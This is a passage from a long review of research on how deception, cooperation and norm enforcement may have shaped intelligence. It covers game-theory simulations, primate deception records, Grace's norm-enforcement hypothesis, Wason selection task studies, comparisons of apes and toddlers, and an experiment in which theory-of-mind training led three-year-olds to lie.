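Once deceivers have replaced the cooperators, each loses 0.1 by hiding its defection and gains nothing in return. Honest defectors avoid this loss, so they take over. Everyone then earns 0, down from 1.0 before the first deceiver arrived, and neither cooperators nor deceivers can spread again from small numbers. Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018), in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, found a similar danger in simulations of fake news, where even a small, temporary invasion of deceivers could shift a large population strongly towards constant defection.

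Deceivers can last only if their spread makes deception less successful before the cooperators disappear. McNally and Jackson suggest that people get better at spotting a trick when they meet it often. They set q, the probability that a trick works, to 1 minus the share of deceivers, so a trick almost always works when it is rare and almost never when nearly everyone uses it.

With the same values of b, c, s and d, the population can now settle into an equal mixture of cooperators and deceivers. At that point q is 0.5, deceivers receive cooperation in 60 per cent of their meetings with cooperators, and both types earn 0.35. Deceivers earn less than cooperators when they become more common and more when they become rarer, so their share moves back towards half. An honest defector would earn only 0.15, so it can't invade.

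The mixture is stable, but everyone would earn almost three times as much if all were cooperators. If conditions change so that the mixture contains too few cooperators, hiding one's defection no longer brings a net benefit, and honest defectors take over as before.

This goes against a strong version of the success claim. Deceivers do as well as cooperators in the stable mixture, and would do better if they were rarer. But they depend on cooperators, so a population of only deceivers would soon stop succeeding.

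The model provides less evidence about intelligence, because it does not represent brains and each player keeps the same type for life. McNally and Jackson argue that deception may require complex psychological abilities, so a benefit from deceiving would favour those abilities too. That is plausible for people, but the young monkey that screams to get food could have learned to do so by coincidence. As they point out, an animal can deceive without meaning to or having any belief about what others think.

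### Deception in 24 primate species

McNally and Jackson also tested a prediction of the model on real animals. If deception exploits cooperation, observers should have recorded more deception in species that cooperate in more ways, because those species offer more opportunities for it. They scored 24 primate species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. They took reports of deception from Byrne and Whiten's collection and added later published cases.

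More cooperative species had more recorded deception. Among free-ranging animals, each additional form of cooperation was associated with an increase of 0.96 in recorded deception on a logarithmic scale (p = 0.010). The analysis controlled for shared ancestry and neocortex ratio. It also controlled for the number of scientific papers about each species, since observers are likely to see more deception in animals they study more. With captive animals included, the increase was 0.72 (p = 0.005).

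Neocortex ratio had no significant effect on deception once cooperation and research effort were controlled for. This weakens the earlier evidence linking deception to a large neocortex, but doesn't rule out the link. Cooperation, brain size and deception may all be related, so their separate effects are hard to estimate from a sample of 24 species.

McNally and Jackson call their results initial support, not an authoritative test. Nearly all the records of deception are anecdotes, and observers may have noticed or interpreted some incidents more readily than others. The scores for cooperation are crude, because a species that shares food once a year gets the same point as one that shares it every day. The correlation also can't show whether cooperation favoured deception, deception came first, or a richer social life led to both.

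### Neighbours and punishers

The 2013 model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, put similar players on a grid where each interacted only with its four nearest neighbours, and more successful players tended to replace less successful ones. Cooperators sometimes recognised honest defectors but never recognised deceivers. Under some conditions, the three types displaced one another in a cycle. Cooperators displaced honest defectors, honest defectors displaced deceivers because hiding reduced the deceivers' payoffs, and deceivers displaced cooperators.

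In this circular competition, making deception a greater burden on deceivers increased their number, up to a point. This is probably because deceivers then displaced cooperators more slowly, which left more cooperators to drive out honest defectors, the deceivers' main rivals. In one set of simulations, making cooperators better at recognising honest defectors reduced the number of honest defectors, but deceivers took their place and the share of cooperators hardly changed. Better detection of obvious cheats may therefore only help the cheats who are harder to detect.

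Punishment doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, simulated public goods games among 100 agents, some of whom punished free-riders. Agents could copy more successful strategies. Without deceivers, about 99 per cent of agents ended up in cooperative roles, which included punishing. With deceivers, who looked like contributors and so escaped punishment, that share fell to 19 per cent. About 62 per cent became free-riders of some kind, and the rest stayed out of the game.

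Sarkadi and colleagues then added agents that gave up some of their own payoff to interrogate others and punish any deceivers they found. This made little difference when one group interrogated suspected deceivers and another punished open free-riders. Cooperation recovered to 77 per cent only when the same agents did both jobs case by case and agents always copied the more successful strategy. When the tendency to copy success was weaker, cooperation reached just 28 per cent. Deception still won if the deceivers were skilled enough at communicating.

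### When the skill to deceive evolves too

In the 2013 model, deceivers never get better at deceiving. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) lets both preferences and cognitive ability evolve. Greater ability directly lowers a player's payoff, but gives the player some chance of deceiving a less able opponent about its preferences and intentions. When no deception occurs, the two players see each other's preferences. The model treats skill at deceiving and skill at avoiding deception as the same ability.

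Heller and Mohlin prove that, in almost all games, a population can be stable only if its members always play in the way that gives the highest total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 1, that means mutual cooperation. Their argument resembles Knight's handshakes. In any population that falls short of the highest total, a few newcomers could act like everyone else when playing against existing members but cooperate better with one another, and so do better overall.

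Even full cooperation is stable only if the gain from cheating is smaller than what Heller and Mohlin call the effective cost of deception. This is the lowest ratio, across all levels of ability, of the cost of greater ability to the chance that it will deceive the least able opponent. Here a cheat gains 7 − 6, or 1 point. Suppose the level of ability with the lowest ratio costs 0.3 points a game and deceives this opponent half the time. The effective cost is then 0.6, so cooperation is unstable. If the ability costs 0.6 points instead, the effective cost is 1.2 and cooperation is stable.

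In this model, a population of able deceivers can't settle into cheating one another, but it may not settle into cooperation either. These results depend heavily on the assumption that equally able players can't deceive each other. In real life, two equally skilled con artists could presumably still fool each other some of the time.

### Players that infer motives

Intelligence could also take the form of theory of mind. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes a player that watches what others do and estimates what they care about. It values each player's payoff in proportion to how strongly it believes that player shares this attitude.

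For example, such a player might be able to give up 1 point so that another player gets 3. If it is 50 per cent sure that the other player is like itself, it values the gift at 1.5 points, so it gives. If the other player then behaves selfishly and the first player's confidence drops below one third, it values the gift at less than 1 point and stops giving. It can also recognise that someone withheld help for a good reason, such as having just been treated badly.

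Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested these players in games whose payoffs and choices changed every time, so players couldn't directly apply a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat. In small populations that also contained selfish and unconditionally generous players, they became the most common type when each pair met at least three times. When pairs met only once, these players still succeeded if enough of the others could see what each player did. They also did better than tit-for-tat and other standard strategies in most versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the researchers tried.

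This is the best evidence among these simulations that understanding others can help a cooperator do well. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can imitate their player's behaviour without becoming a conditional cooperator. That is true of someone who imitates it forever, but Hume's knave has to imitate it only until a large enough opportunity comes along. The simulations didn't include such a knave. In the varied games, selfish players took the highest payoff available in each decision, and no rival used a theory of mind to work out how long to wait before cheating. Unlike McNally's simulations, these also didn't penalise players for extra reasoning.

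*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* describes simulated agents that use theory of mind to mislead. An agent that knows another is watching chooses actions that reveal less about what it wants, or that suggest something false. A watcher that expects this protects itself by partly ignoring what it sees, so honest players get less credit for good behaviour. If Ben discovers that Dana can stage a clean counter, he may give her less credit on the days when she really has cleaned the kitchen.

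## Katja Grace's hypothesis that intelligence grew from enforcing norms

Dana can sometimes get out of her turn without hiding anything. If she cleans the bathroom in a week when she was due to clean the kitchen, her housemates have to decide whether that counts. Their rota is a norm, a shared rule about conduct that people are criticised or punished for breaking, and most norms leave room for arguments about what counts as following them. Some writers think human intelligence grew out of such arguments, but they disagree about whether it came from making excuses or from seeing through them.

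### Hanson's rule-benders

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Homo Hypocritus*, starts from a puzzle about foragers. Social intelligence is useful to chimpanzees because the top chimpanzee is often the one with the strongest allies, and those allies get the best food and mates. But anthropologists report that nomadic foragers, who probably live much as our distant ancestors did, insist on sharing food and don't let anyone dominate. They avoid, exile or even kill men who try. A clever schemer in such a group can't seize food with the help of his friends, so large brains should have become less useful, yet humans have the largest brains of any primate.

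Hanson's answer is that norms expressed in language are vague. For example, it may be unclear how much food a hunter has to give away, or how good it has to be, to count as sharing. People can take advantage of this by forming alliances over matters that no norm covers, or by stopping just short of a violation. They can also persuade witnesses to keep quiet, argue that an act broke no rule, or agree with their allies on how to describe it in public. Hanson's rule-benders can therefore succeed by talking, whereas cheats in the earlier model of tactical deceivers succeeded only by concealing what they did.

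He adds that people could prevent much of this with clear and simple rules, but seem to prefer rules that require judgement. Foragers often forbid sex with many more relatives than they need to for genetic reasons, and some punish sorcery without concrete evidence. These examples are suggestive, but vague rules also have an innocent explanation, which is that they allow reasonable exceptions. For example, a cleaning rota with no exceptions would make a housemate with flu take their turn.

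### Deceiving oneself first

Most norms come with another norm against deliberately looking for loopholes. Hanson therefore thinks people bend rules best when they don't know they are doing it. This builds on a 1976 idea from the biologist Robert Trivers. If animals often deceive one another, natural selection will favour those that can spot the signs of deceit. It may then also favour deceivers that hide the truth from themselves, because they won't show signs of knowing that they are deceiving.

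In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Hanson applied this idea to everyday life. They argued that people are often unaware of their selfish motives, and that the conscious mind works like a press secretary, giving respectable reasons for decisions it didn't make.

Self-deception would weaken the protection that Frank thought visible emotions provide. If Dana sincerely believes that the bathroom counts, she feels no guilt, so Ben can't see any in her face. She may even want to do her share, think carefully about what is fair, and still arrive at the answer that suits her. But unlike a deliberate cheat, she has fooled herself about how much she contributes, so she may not understand why her housemates are annoyed until they ask her to leave.

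### Grace's alternative

The researcher Katja Grace proposed the "principled intelligence hypothesis" in a short essay in 2018. She accepted for the sake of argument that human minds grew out of a contest between people who enforce norms and people who evade them. But she suggested that what we usually call intelligence came from enforcing norms rather than evading them.

Her reason is that an enforcer needs rules that cover cases nobody has imagined. If the housemates accept Dana's excuse about the bathroom this week, somebody will offer to take out the bins next week. To prevent this, they must work out what the rota is for and apply the same principle to every later excuse. Grace sees a similar skill in science, where people look for one law behind many different events and notice when something doesn't fit. Mathematicians, too, set up rules and work out what they imply.

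The comparison is imperfect, because astronomers have to consider that their theory may be wrong when a planet strays from its predicted path, while Dana's housemates blame her if she doesn't follow the rota. Enforcing norms could therefore teach people to notice exceptions without teaching them to revise their principles. Still, both activities require working out what a general statement implies about a new case.

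Grace first argues that if intelligence evolved for evading rules, the cleverest people should be good at it and enjoy situations where the rules are unclear. She points instead to the familiar stereotype of the brilliant person who wants more rules and finds borderline cases distressing.

Grace recognised that such people may simply be memorable. One reader replied that clever people without a particular social difficulty are better than average at using a norm against an enemy and at explaining away their own breaches of it. The argument also depends on inferring what people can do from what they like. Grace, for example, disliked breaking rules but thought she was rather good at making excuses.

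Her second argument is that competition alone doesn't explain general intelligence. Animals have competed with their own kind for food since they lived in the sea, but only humans learned to build spaceships. If people became clever merely by competing to cheat one another, it is unclear why this contest had such an unusual result. A contest in generalising and spotting deviations would explain it better, because science uses those skills.

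Some readers offered a simpler explanation. A swordfish may gain little from being slightly cleverer at hunting tuna, and a bigger brain would use more energy. Among people, even a small advantage in intelligence is useful, and their competition with each other keeps escalating, as Humphrey described. Fire also let humans get more energy from the same food. These differences could explain why human brains kept growing, but not why they became good at physics. But evading norms might explain skill at physics as well as enforcing them does, since someone who makes good excuses also has to deal with many kinds of rules.

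### Excuses and the price of enforcement

Grace saw that making excuses might use the same skill as enforcing rules. A guest hiding from a party in the kitchen can say he came to look for the drinks. He fits the same facts to a different story, as someone might when describing the economy as a kind of nervous system. She suggested that this resembles inventing theories, though perhaps not good ones. But people who know the facts can question an excuse, so a skilled excuse-maker needs some sense of which stories they will believe.

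Her other worry was that enforcers may not gain anything. Suppose that making Dana clean the kitchen is worth 2 points to each of her three housemates, and that whoever confronts her loses 3 points to the awkwardness. The three housemates gain 3 points in total, but the one who speaks up loses 1 while the other two gain 2 each, so everyone would rather leave it to somebody else. Enforcement is then a public good, and a tendency to provide it shouldn't spread unless enforcers get something extra.

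Readers suggested two things that people might gain by enforcing norms. One is political advantage, since people can enforce norms selectively against their rivals. This probably happens often, but it fits Hanson's theory better than Grace's. Someone who condemns a rival and excuses a friend for the same act needs to argue both sides well, and would find a consistent principle inconvenient.

The other suggestion was that people who enforce a norm at some personal sacrifice show others that they can be trusted, which may bring them better partners later. This fits Grace's hypothesis better, because people would learn little about someone's honesty from seeing them apply the rule only to their enemies. But Hume's knave could still be strict about other people's small offences to gain the trust he needs to commit a large one.

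Some evidence fits this second suggestion. In laboratory games, people will pay to punish a player who has treated someone else badly. But *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) reports that people in Western countries seldom do this in more natural experiments when nobody is watching. In small-scale societies, people rarely punish others when doing so leaves them worse off, unless they or their relatives have suffered serious harm. Heyes thinks that players in the laboratory may partly want to impress the experimenters, who are always watching. If so, enforcers gain partly by earning a good reputation.

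### Catching cheats

Grace offered her hypothesis without experimental evidence and said she didn't know the relevant literature. Psychologists had for decades been studying how people check rules, using a puzzle called the Wason selection task. In one version, four cards show A, T, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether any of them breaks the rule.

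The answer is A and 7, because only a card that pairs an A with a number other than 4 breaks the rule. Most people choose A and 4. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys, 2013) reports that typically about 10 per cent choose correctly. In another version, each card describes one person, and the rule is that anyone who drives my car has to fill it up afterwards. In versions like this, 65 to 80 per cent correctly check the person who drove the car and the person who didn't fill it up.

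Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, attribute the difference to a specialised ability to detect cheats. They argue that people can't keep exchanging favours unless they can identify those who take a benefit without giving anything back. In their experiments, people didn't reliably look for violations when the violation was accidental, when it brought the violator no benefit, or when the situation made cheating difficult. An ordinary concern about losses wouldn't explain this, since the car's owner loses the same amount of petrol whether the driver forgot or meant to cheat.

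If Cosmides and colleagues are right, their results are a problem for Grace's hypothesis. Most people can spot cheating in an exchange but fail when they need the same logic for letters and numbers. A specialised cheat detector would support a version of her claim about where intelligence came from, but it wouldn't explain how anyone came to do mathematics.

Other psychologists doubt that the task reveals a cheat detector at all. In *Relevance Theory explains the Selection Task*, Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) argue that people choose cards by working out what the rule implies in that context. People start with the implications that come to mind most easily, stop when the rule seems relevant enough, and choose the cards that test those implications. A story about borrowing a car makes it easy to think of someone who drives it and doesn't fill it up, while the story about letters and numbers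 doesn't bring the corresponding case to mind. In *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, Sperber and Girotto conclude that comprehension usually settles people's choices before other kinds of reasoning can affect them, so psychologists have greatly overestimated what the task shows about reasoning.

Van Lier and colleagues tested whether catching cheats depends on general mental capacity. In their main experiment, 281 students read a story and then chose cards, some while trying to remember a pattern of dots. This extra burden made students worse at checking an ordinary descriptive rule, but not at catching cheats, which suggests that catching cheats takes little effort once people have understood the story. In an earlier study that added the burden before people read the story, they did worse at catching cheats. Both results also fit Sperber's explanation, since he thinks people mostly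 solve the problem while making sense of the story.

Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011), in *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content*, reached a different conclusion by giving 112 sixth-form students 70 problems each. Some rules concerned exchanges, some concerned physical danger, and some were arbitrary, such as a rule that diet soda must come in a purple container. The students did better on exchanges and danger than on arbitrary rules. But those who were good at one kind tended to be good at the others, and general intelligence correlated with all three:

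| Kind of rule | Correlation with general intelligence |
|---|---|
| Social exchange | 0.44 |
| Physical danger | 0.36 |
| Arbitrary | 0.25 |

Kaufman and colleagues think these correlations differ mostly because the arbitrary problems are a less reliable test. But correcting for the reliability of the reasoning problems narrows the gap only slightly, with correlations of about 0.51 for social exchange and 0.36 for arbitrary rules. More intelligent students clearly did better on the social problems as well as the unfamiliar ones. However, the students had only four seconds per card, which may have made even the social problems demanding.

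These findings are compatible if people have some specialised help in reasoning about exchanges and also use general reasoning when a problem is hard enough. An earlier study that Kaufman and colleagues describe is consistent with this. Everyone who solved an abstract version of the task also solved a social one, but only 28 per cent of those who failed the abstract version solved the social one. Grace could say that abstract reasoning grew from the ability to catch cheats, but the same pattern would appear if abstract problems were just harder.

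### Intelligence and Machiavellian personality

The selection task tests only the cat's side of the game. Much of the research closest to the mouse's side uses questionnaires that measure Machiavellianism as a personality trait. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with 10,313 participants to see whether intelligent people score higher on Machiavellianism, narcissism, or psychopathy. It found no consistent relationship between intelligence and any of the three. For Machiavellianism, the correlation was slightly positive among students (0.08) and slightly negative among other people (−0.04).

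*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) found a correlation of 0.02 between intelligence and Machiavellianism, based on 15 results from 1,901 people, after excluding tests that were too unreliable. The website Clearer Thinking found a correlation of −0.02 in a separate sample of 701 people. Some studies differ, including one with preliminary evidence of a positive link, described in *Evil geniuses?* (Dolan, 2018) on the psychology news site PsyPost. But the combined results suggest that intelligent people are about as willing to manipulate others as anyone else.

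Clever people don't score lower on Machiavellianism, which counts against Grace's stereotype that they generally dislike bending rules. This finding counts less against Hanson, because in his account the best rule-benders sincerely believe they are honest and would say so on a questionnaire.

Michels points out that these results concern the wish to manipulate people, not the ability. Grace's nervous rule-followers could be good at finding loopholes but unwilling to use them.

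### Where norms in the mind come from

Grace's hypothesis can be right only if norm enforcement is old enough to have shaped the human brain, and many researchers think it is. In an influential 2006 account, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people are born with one mechanism that learns their group's norms and another that stores the norms and motivates people to follow them and punish those who don't. Children seem to adopt norms early. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet plays a game the wrong way, and six-year-olds will give something up to punish unfair sharing between other people.

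Heyes thinks this evidence doesn't show that the mechanisms are innate. Reading is important in many societies, but people invented it too recently for evolution to have produced a special mechanism for it. Different societies may have arrived at norms separately because they faced similar problems. Children can also learn norms from their parents' casual remarks and emotional reactions, without formal teaching. In Heyes's theory, people inherit general learning processes that many animals share, and growing up among other people turns their abilities to reason and understand minds into a capacity for thinking about norms.

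This reverses Grace's order of events, since reasoning comes first and people use it to develop their understanding of norms. It also doesn't support the definition claim. A person who grew up alone might never learn to think about norms, but could still have much of the reasoning that others use to develop that ability.

Heyes also describes evidence that people are less principled about norms than Grace's enforcers need to be. They often confuse what is common with what is right, and an enforcer who goes by what most people do has little need for a theory. When researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group usually listened to one kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and some said it wasn't allowed. Adults in 30 European countries similarly rated questionable behaviour as easier to justify if they thought it was common.

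Many norms also apply too narrowly to require much generalising. Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022), in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, gives the example of the Hadza of Tanzania, who reserve certain cuts of meat for men who have proved they can hunt big game. A norm against hurting innocent bystanders covers far more people and situations. Gonzalez-Cabrera thinks our ancestors' ability to represent norms developed as their skill at choosing means to ends, which other great apes share, evolved together with a newer ability to form joint goals and plans. In that account, cooperation matters at least as much as catching cheats.

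*The skilful origins of human normative cognition* (Birch, 2021) suggests that people first evolved the ability to follow norms for crafts such as toolmaking, then used it for social rules, with ritual helping them move from concrete techniques to abstract norms. Someone learning to make a stone axe needs a standard for the right way to strike, and a teacher needs to notice when the learner departs from it. Grace would recognise the skill of comparing what someone does with a general standard. But a learner who strikes the stone badly isn't cheating anyone, so Birch's theory explains this skill without a contest between enforcers and evaders.

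### Testing for one skill or two

Existing studies can't show whether enforcing and evading norms depend on the same skill, because they rarely measure both in the same people. A better experiment would give participants ambiguous cases like Dana's bathroom and have them argue in some cases that the person broke the rule, and in others that she didn't. Judges who didn't know the participants would score the arguments, and the researchers would pay participants for success on either side, so that a dislike of rule-breaking mattered less. The participants would also take tests of abstract reasoning that didn't involve people.

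If accusing and defending draw on one shared skill, the best accusers should also be the best defenders, even among people of equal general intelligence and verbal ability. If there are two separate skills, some people should be much better at one side than the other, and practice at accusing should do little to improve defending. Grace's hypothesis predicts more specifically that abstract reasoning will be more closely related to accusing than to defending. Many lawyers prosecute for part of their careers and defend for the rest, which is some reason to doubt this.

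Even if abstract reasoning were more closely linked to accusing, that wouldn't prove that abstract reasoning evolved from enforcement. Birch's toolmakers might show the same pattern, because they too had to compare particular actions with a general standard.

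## Apes, toddlers and children taught to read minds

In Birch's account of toolmaking, a learner gets more out of a lesson if he realises that the teacher is trying to help him. The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks that other apes rarely realise that anyone is trying to help them. In *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005), Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues argue that the crucial difference between human thought and that of other species is shared intentionality, the ability to take part in joint activities with shared goals and intentions.

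In *Cooperation and human cognition* (2007), Moll and Tomasello base a version of the origin claim on this idea, proposing that competition was the main force behind intelligence in primates generally, but that cooperation produced the abilities only humans have. They call this the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that children's mental skills develop through their dealings with other people.

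### Joint goals

Moll and Tomasello count an activity as cooperation only if the partners commit themselves to a joint goal, take complementary roles, and help each other with those roles if necessary. If Dana washes the dishes while Ben dries them, and she passes him a fresh towel when his is soaked, they are cooperating in this sense. Two housemates who each wash their own plate at the same sink, taking care not to bump elbows, are only coordinating.

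Chimpanzees in the Taï forest hunt monkeys in groups. Some researchers say they take roles, with one driving the monkey, others blocking its escape and another waiting in ambush. Moll and Tomasello think it more plausible that each chimpanzee takes whatever position is still free and hunts for itself.

Their main evidence comes from experiments in which a human partner suddenly stopped taking part. Three young chimpanzees that had grown up with people worked well with an adult on tasks such as getting food out of a device. But when the adult stopped, none tried to get him to continue, even with food at stake. The researchers gave similar tasks to children aged 18 and 24 months, and every child tried at least once to bring the adult back. Some took him by the arm and pulled him to the apparatus.

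The chimpanzees' passivity is hard to explain as an inability to ask, because in other studies captive chimpanzees pointed to out-of-reach food so that a person would fetch it. Moll and Tomasello describe this as using the person as a "social tool", much as Bobby used the two youngsters at the juice fountain. But the evidence of passivity comes from only three chimpanzees, and a chimpanzee that had given up on an unreliable partner would also be passive. The children may have thought of the game as something "we" were doing, which is the first step in team reasoning, or they may just have been enjoying it.

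### Pointing and reaching

People who share a goal can also share attention: they attend to the same thing and both know that they do. This gives a gesture its meaning. If Dana points to the bin while she and Ben are tidying up, he understands that it needs emptying, but if they are looking for a lost key, he understands that he should search in it. Infants already interpret pointing this way at 18 months. They put a toy ring in the basket when an adult who had been tidying up with them pointed to it, but not when the person pointing was another adult who hadn't been there for the tidying.

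Chimpanzees generally fail a simpler test, in which a person points to the container that holds food. The chimpanzee looks at the container but then chooses at random. Yet if the person reaches for the container and can't get to it, chimpanzees choose correctly. Moll and Tomasello conclude that chimpanzees understand that a person reaching for something wants it, but not that a person pointing is trying to tell them something useful.

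Chimpanzees understand more when they are competing. In one series of experiments, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one wanted the same food. The low-ranking animal avoided pieces that the dominant one could see and went for those behind a barrier. It also took account of whether the dominant animal had watched the experimenters hide the food. These chimpanzees evidently knew something about what others see and know, and used it to get more food for themselves.

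This could mean that chimpanzees can't understand an offer of help, or only that they don't expect one. Chimpanzees compete for food all their lives, and a companion that knew where to find some would normally take it, so they have little reason to wonder what a helpful gesture means. Moll and Tomasello write that chimpanzees "do not know or care" why the person is indicating one container, which leaves both explanations open.

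### How cooperation could have changed thinking

Moll and Tomasello also explain how cooperation might improve thinking about other matters. They argue that children get the idea of a perspective by attending to something with another person and then noticing that that person sees it differently. In one study, infants of 14 and 18 months had to work out which of three toys was new to an adult. They succeeded if they had played with the other two toys together with her, but not if they had only watched her play with them.

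Over the next few years, children learn from misunderstandings in conversation that people can know and believe different things. On this view, they learn to recognise false beliefs through years of sharing attention and talking. A liar has to create a false belief, so cooperation would help to develop the ability people need to deceive one another.

*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* raises three objections to the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis. One is that monkeys and apes also live in groups because they cooperate, particularly against predators, so cooperation can't be what distinguishes humans. Another is that a special explanation for a single species should be a last resort. Moll and Tomasello could answer the first with their strict definition of cooperation, since animals can be safer in a group without having a joint goal. But they do overstate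 the contrast with Humphrey, whom they present as a theorist of competition although he thought the chief role of intellect was to hold society together.

*Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* points out that the benefits of cooperation today don't explain why it developed in our ancestors and not in those of chimpanzees. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) describe Tomasello's answer, that early human adults had to find food together to survive. That would explain why good partners did better once people depended on one another, but not why chimpanzees' ancestors didn't come to depend on one another too.

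### Sixteen tests for apes and toddlers

If cooperation and culture shaped human intelligence, young children should be ahead of apes in social understanding before they are ahead in much else. If humans just have more general intelligence, children should be ahead in everything. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans in a care centre in Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks.

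Ten tasks were about the physical world. They included tracking a reward as its container moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, and working out from a noise where a reward was. The six social tasks included copying the solution to a problem, following someone's gaze, and working out what a person had tried and failed to do. None tested whether the participant understood false beliefs. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

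| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* cites a similar result for bonobos.

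But the averages depend heavily on two tasks. Social learning was a single task with three trials, but it made up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. One physical task, which tested causality, gave each participant a single chance to get a reward with a stick. Only 23 per cent of the children succeeded, compared with 74 per cent of the chimpanzees. Without that task, the children would have scored about 73 per cent on the physical tasks and the chimpanzees about 67 per cent.

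Guessing also makes differences on the physical tasks look smaller, because it could produce a right answer on 90 per cent of these tasks but only a third of the social ones. Suppose one animal knows the answer on 40 per cent of trials, another knows it on 20 per cent, and both otherwise guess between two cups. They will score 70 and 60 per cent, so a 20-point difference in knowledge becomes a 10-point difference in scores. The children's advantage was still much greater on the social tasks, but the results don't rule out a smaller advantage in general ability as well.

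The children beat the apes on the three causality tasks that didn't involve using a tool. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may instead be better at understanding hidden causes of every kind, including the beliefs and desires that cause people's behaviour. They suggest that even then, this understanding may have evolved for dealing with people and been applied to physical objects later. The test scores can't show which use came first.

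### Human testers and sanctuary apes

People designed and gave the tests, which may have favored the children because only they were dealing with their own species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether the partner was a human or another ape. Shyness doesn't explain the results either, since the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects, and boldness was unrelated to social scores.

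They also mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. This seems to support the critics at least as much. Dogs have lived with people for thousands of years, and if that is enough for them to outperform chimpanzees on social tasks, those tasks may partly measure how well an animal is attuned to humans.

Upbringing is harder to account for. The children had been using language for about a year, and had presumably spent their lives with adults who pointed things out to them. The apes had grown up in close contact with human keepers, in what Herrmann and colleagues call the richest environments available to captive apes, but that isn't the same as growing up in a family. Their good scores on the physical tasks make it unlikely that captivity had harmed their general intelligence, but it may have given them little practice at the skills the social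 tasks required. Experience clearly affects some of these skills, since apes that have had a lot of contact with people sometimes learn to point for them, while nobody has reliably recorded one ape pointing for another.

Herrmann and colleagues can accept much of this, because in their theory a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. They only need to show that children are born more ready to learn from others than apes are. Comparing children from ordinary homes with apes from sanctuaries can't separate the effect of that readiness from the effect of experience.

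According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten other primate species and four kinds of parrot. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys did about as well as the apes. Ravens also performed much like apes. Either these animals are more alike than most people suppose, or the tasks are too coarse to detect the differences. If they are too coarse, the tie between chimpanzees and toddlers on the physical tasks is weaker evidence that their abilities are similar.

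The battery's results count somewhat against the definition claim. Chimpanzees matched the children at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, although Tomasello thinks chimpanzees can't form a joint goal. One could reply that toddlers aren't generally intelligent yet either, and that becoming so depends on cooperation. But that reply concerns how human minds develop, and a different kind of mind might develop the same abilities another way.

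### Teaching three-year-olds to understand false beliefs

Children usually begin to pass false-belief tests at four or five. Lying also develops in early childhood, but the two might develop together without either causing the other. Ding and colleagues therefore taught theory of mind to some children who didn't yet lie and compared them with others who had different lessons (*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, 2015).

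The researchers first used a hiding game to select children. The child hid a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and always chose the cup the child indicated, so the child could keep the sweet only by pointing to the empty cup. The researchers selected 42 children of about three who told the truth in all ten rounds.

The researchers randomly assigned the children to training in theory of mind or, as a control, in reasoning about quantities, with six sessions over about two weeks. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes one of the theory-of-mind lessons. Children saw a pencil box, guessed that it held pencils, and found that it held something else. They then had to say what another person who hadn't looked inside would think was in it.

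When the children played the hiding game again, those who had learned about beliefs lied in about six of the ten rounds on average, and the control group in fewer than two, as South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015) reports. The difference lasted more than a month. Both groups lied more over time, so the training seems to have sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

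This is good evidence that theory of mind helps children to deceive. The children were assigned to groups at random, and both groups had the same number of sessions, so extra practice with adults doesn't explain the result. The children wanted to keep the sweets from the start, and the lessons gave them a way to do it. The lessons may also have made fooling an adult seem fun, but the control group's behaviour suggests that wanting the sweets wasn't enough by itself.

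The experiment doesn't show that the training made the children dishonest in general. Misleading the other player is a way to win a hiding game, like bluffing at cards, and a three-year-old who has learned to do it may be no more likely to lie to a friend. The experiment also didn't test whether the training made children more helpful.

### Later studies of lying

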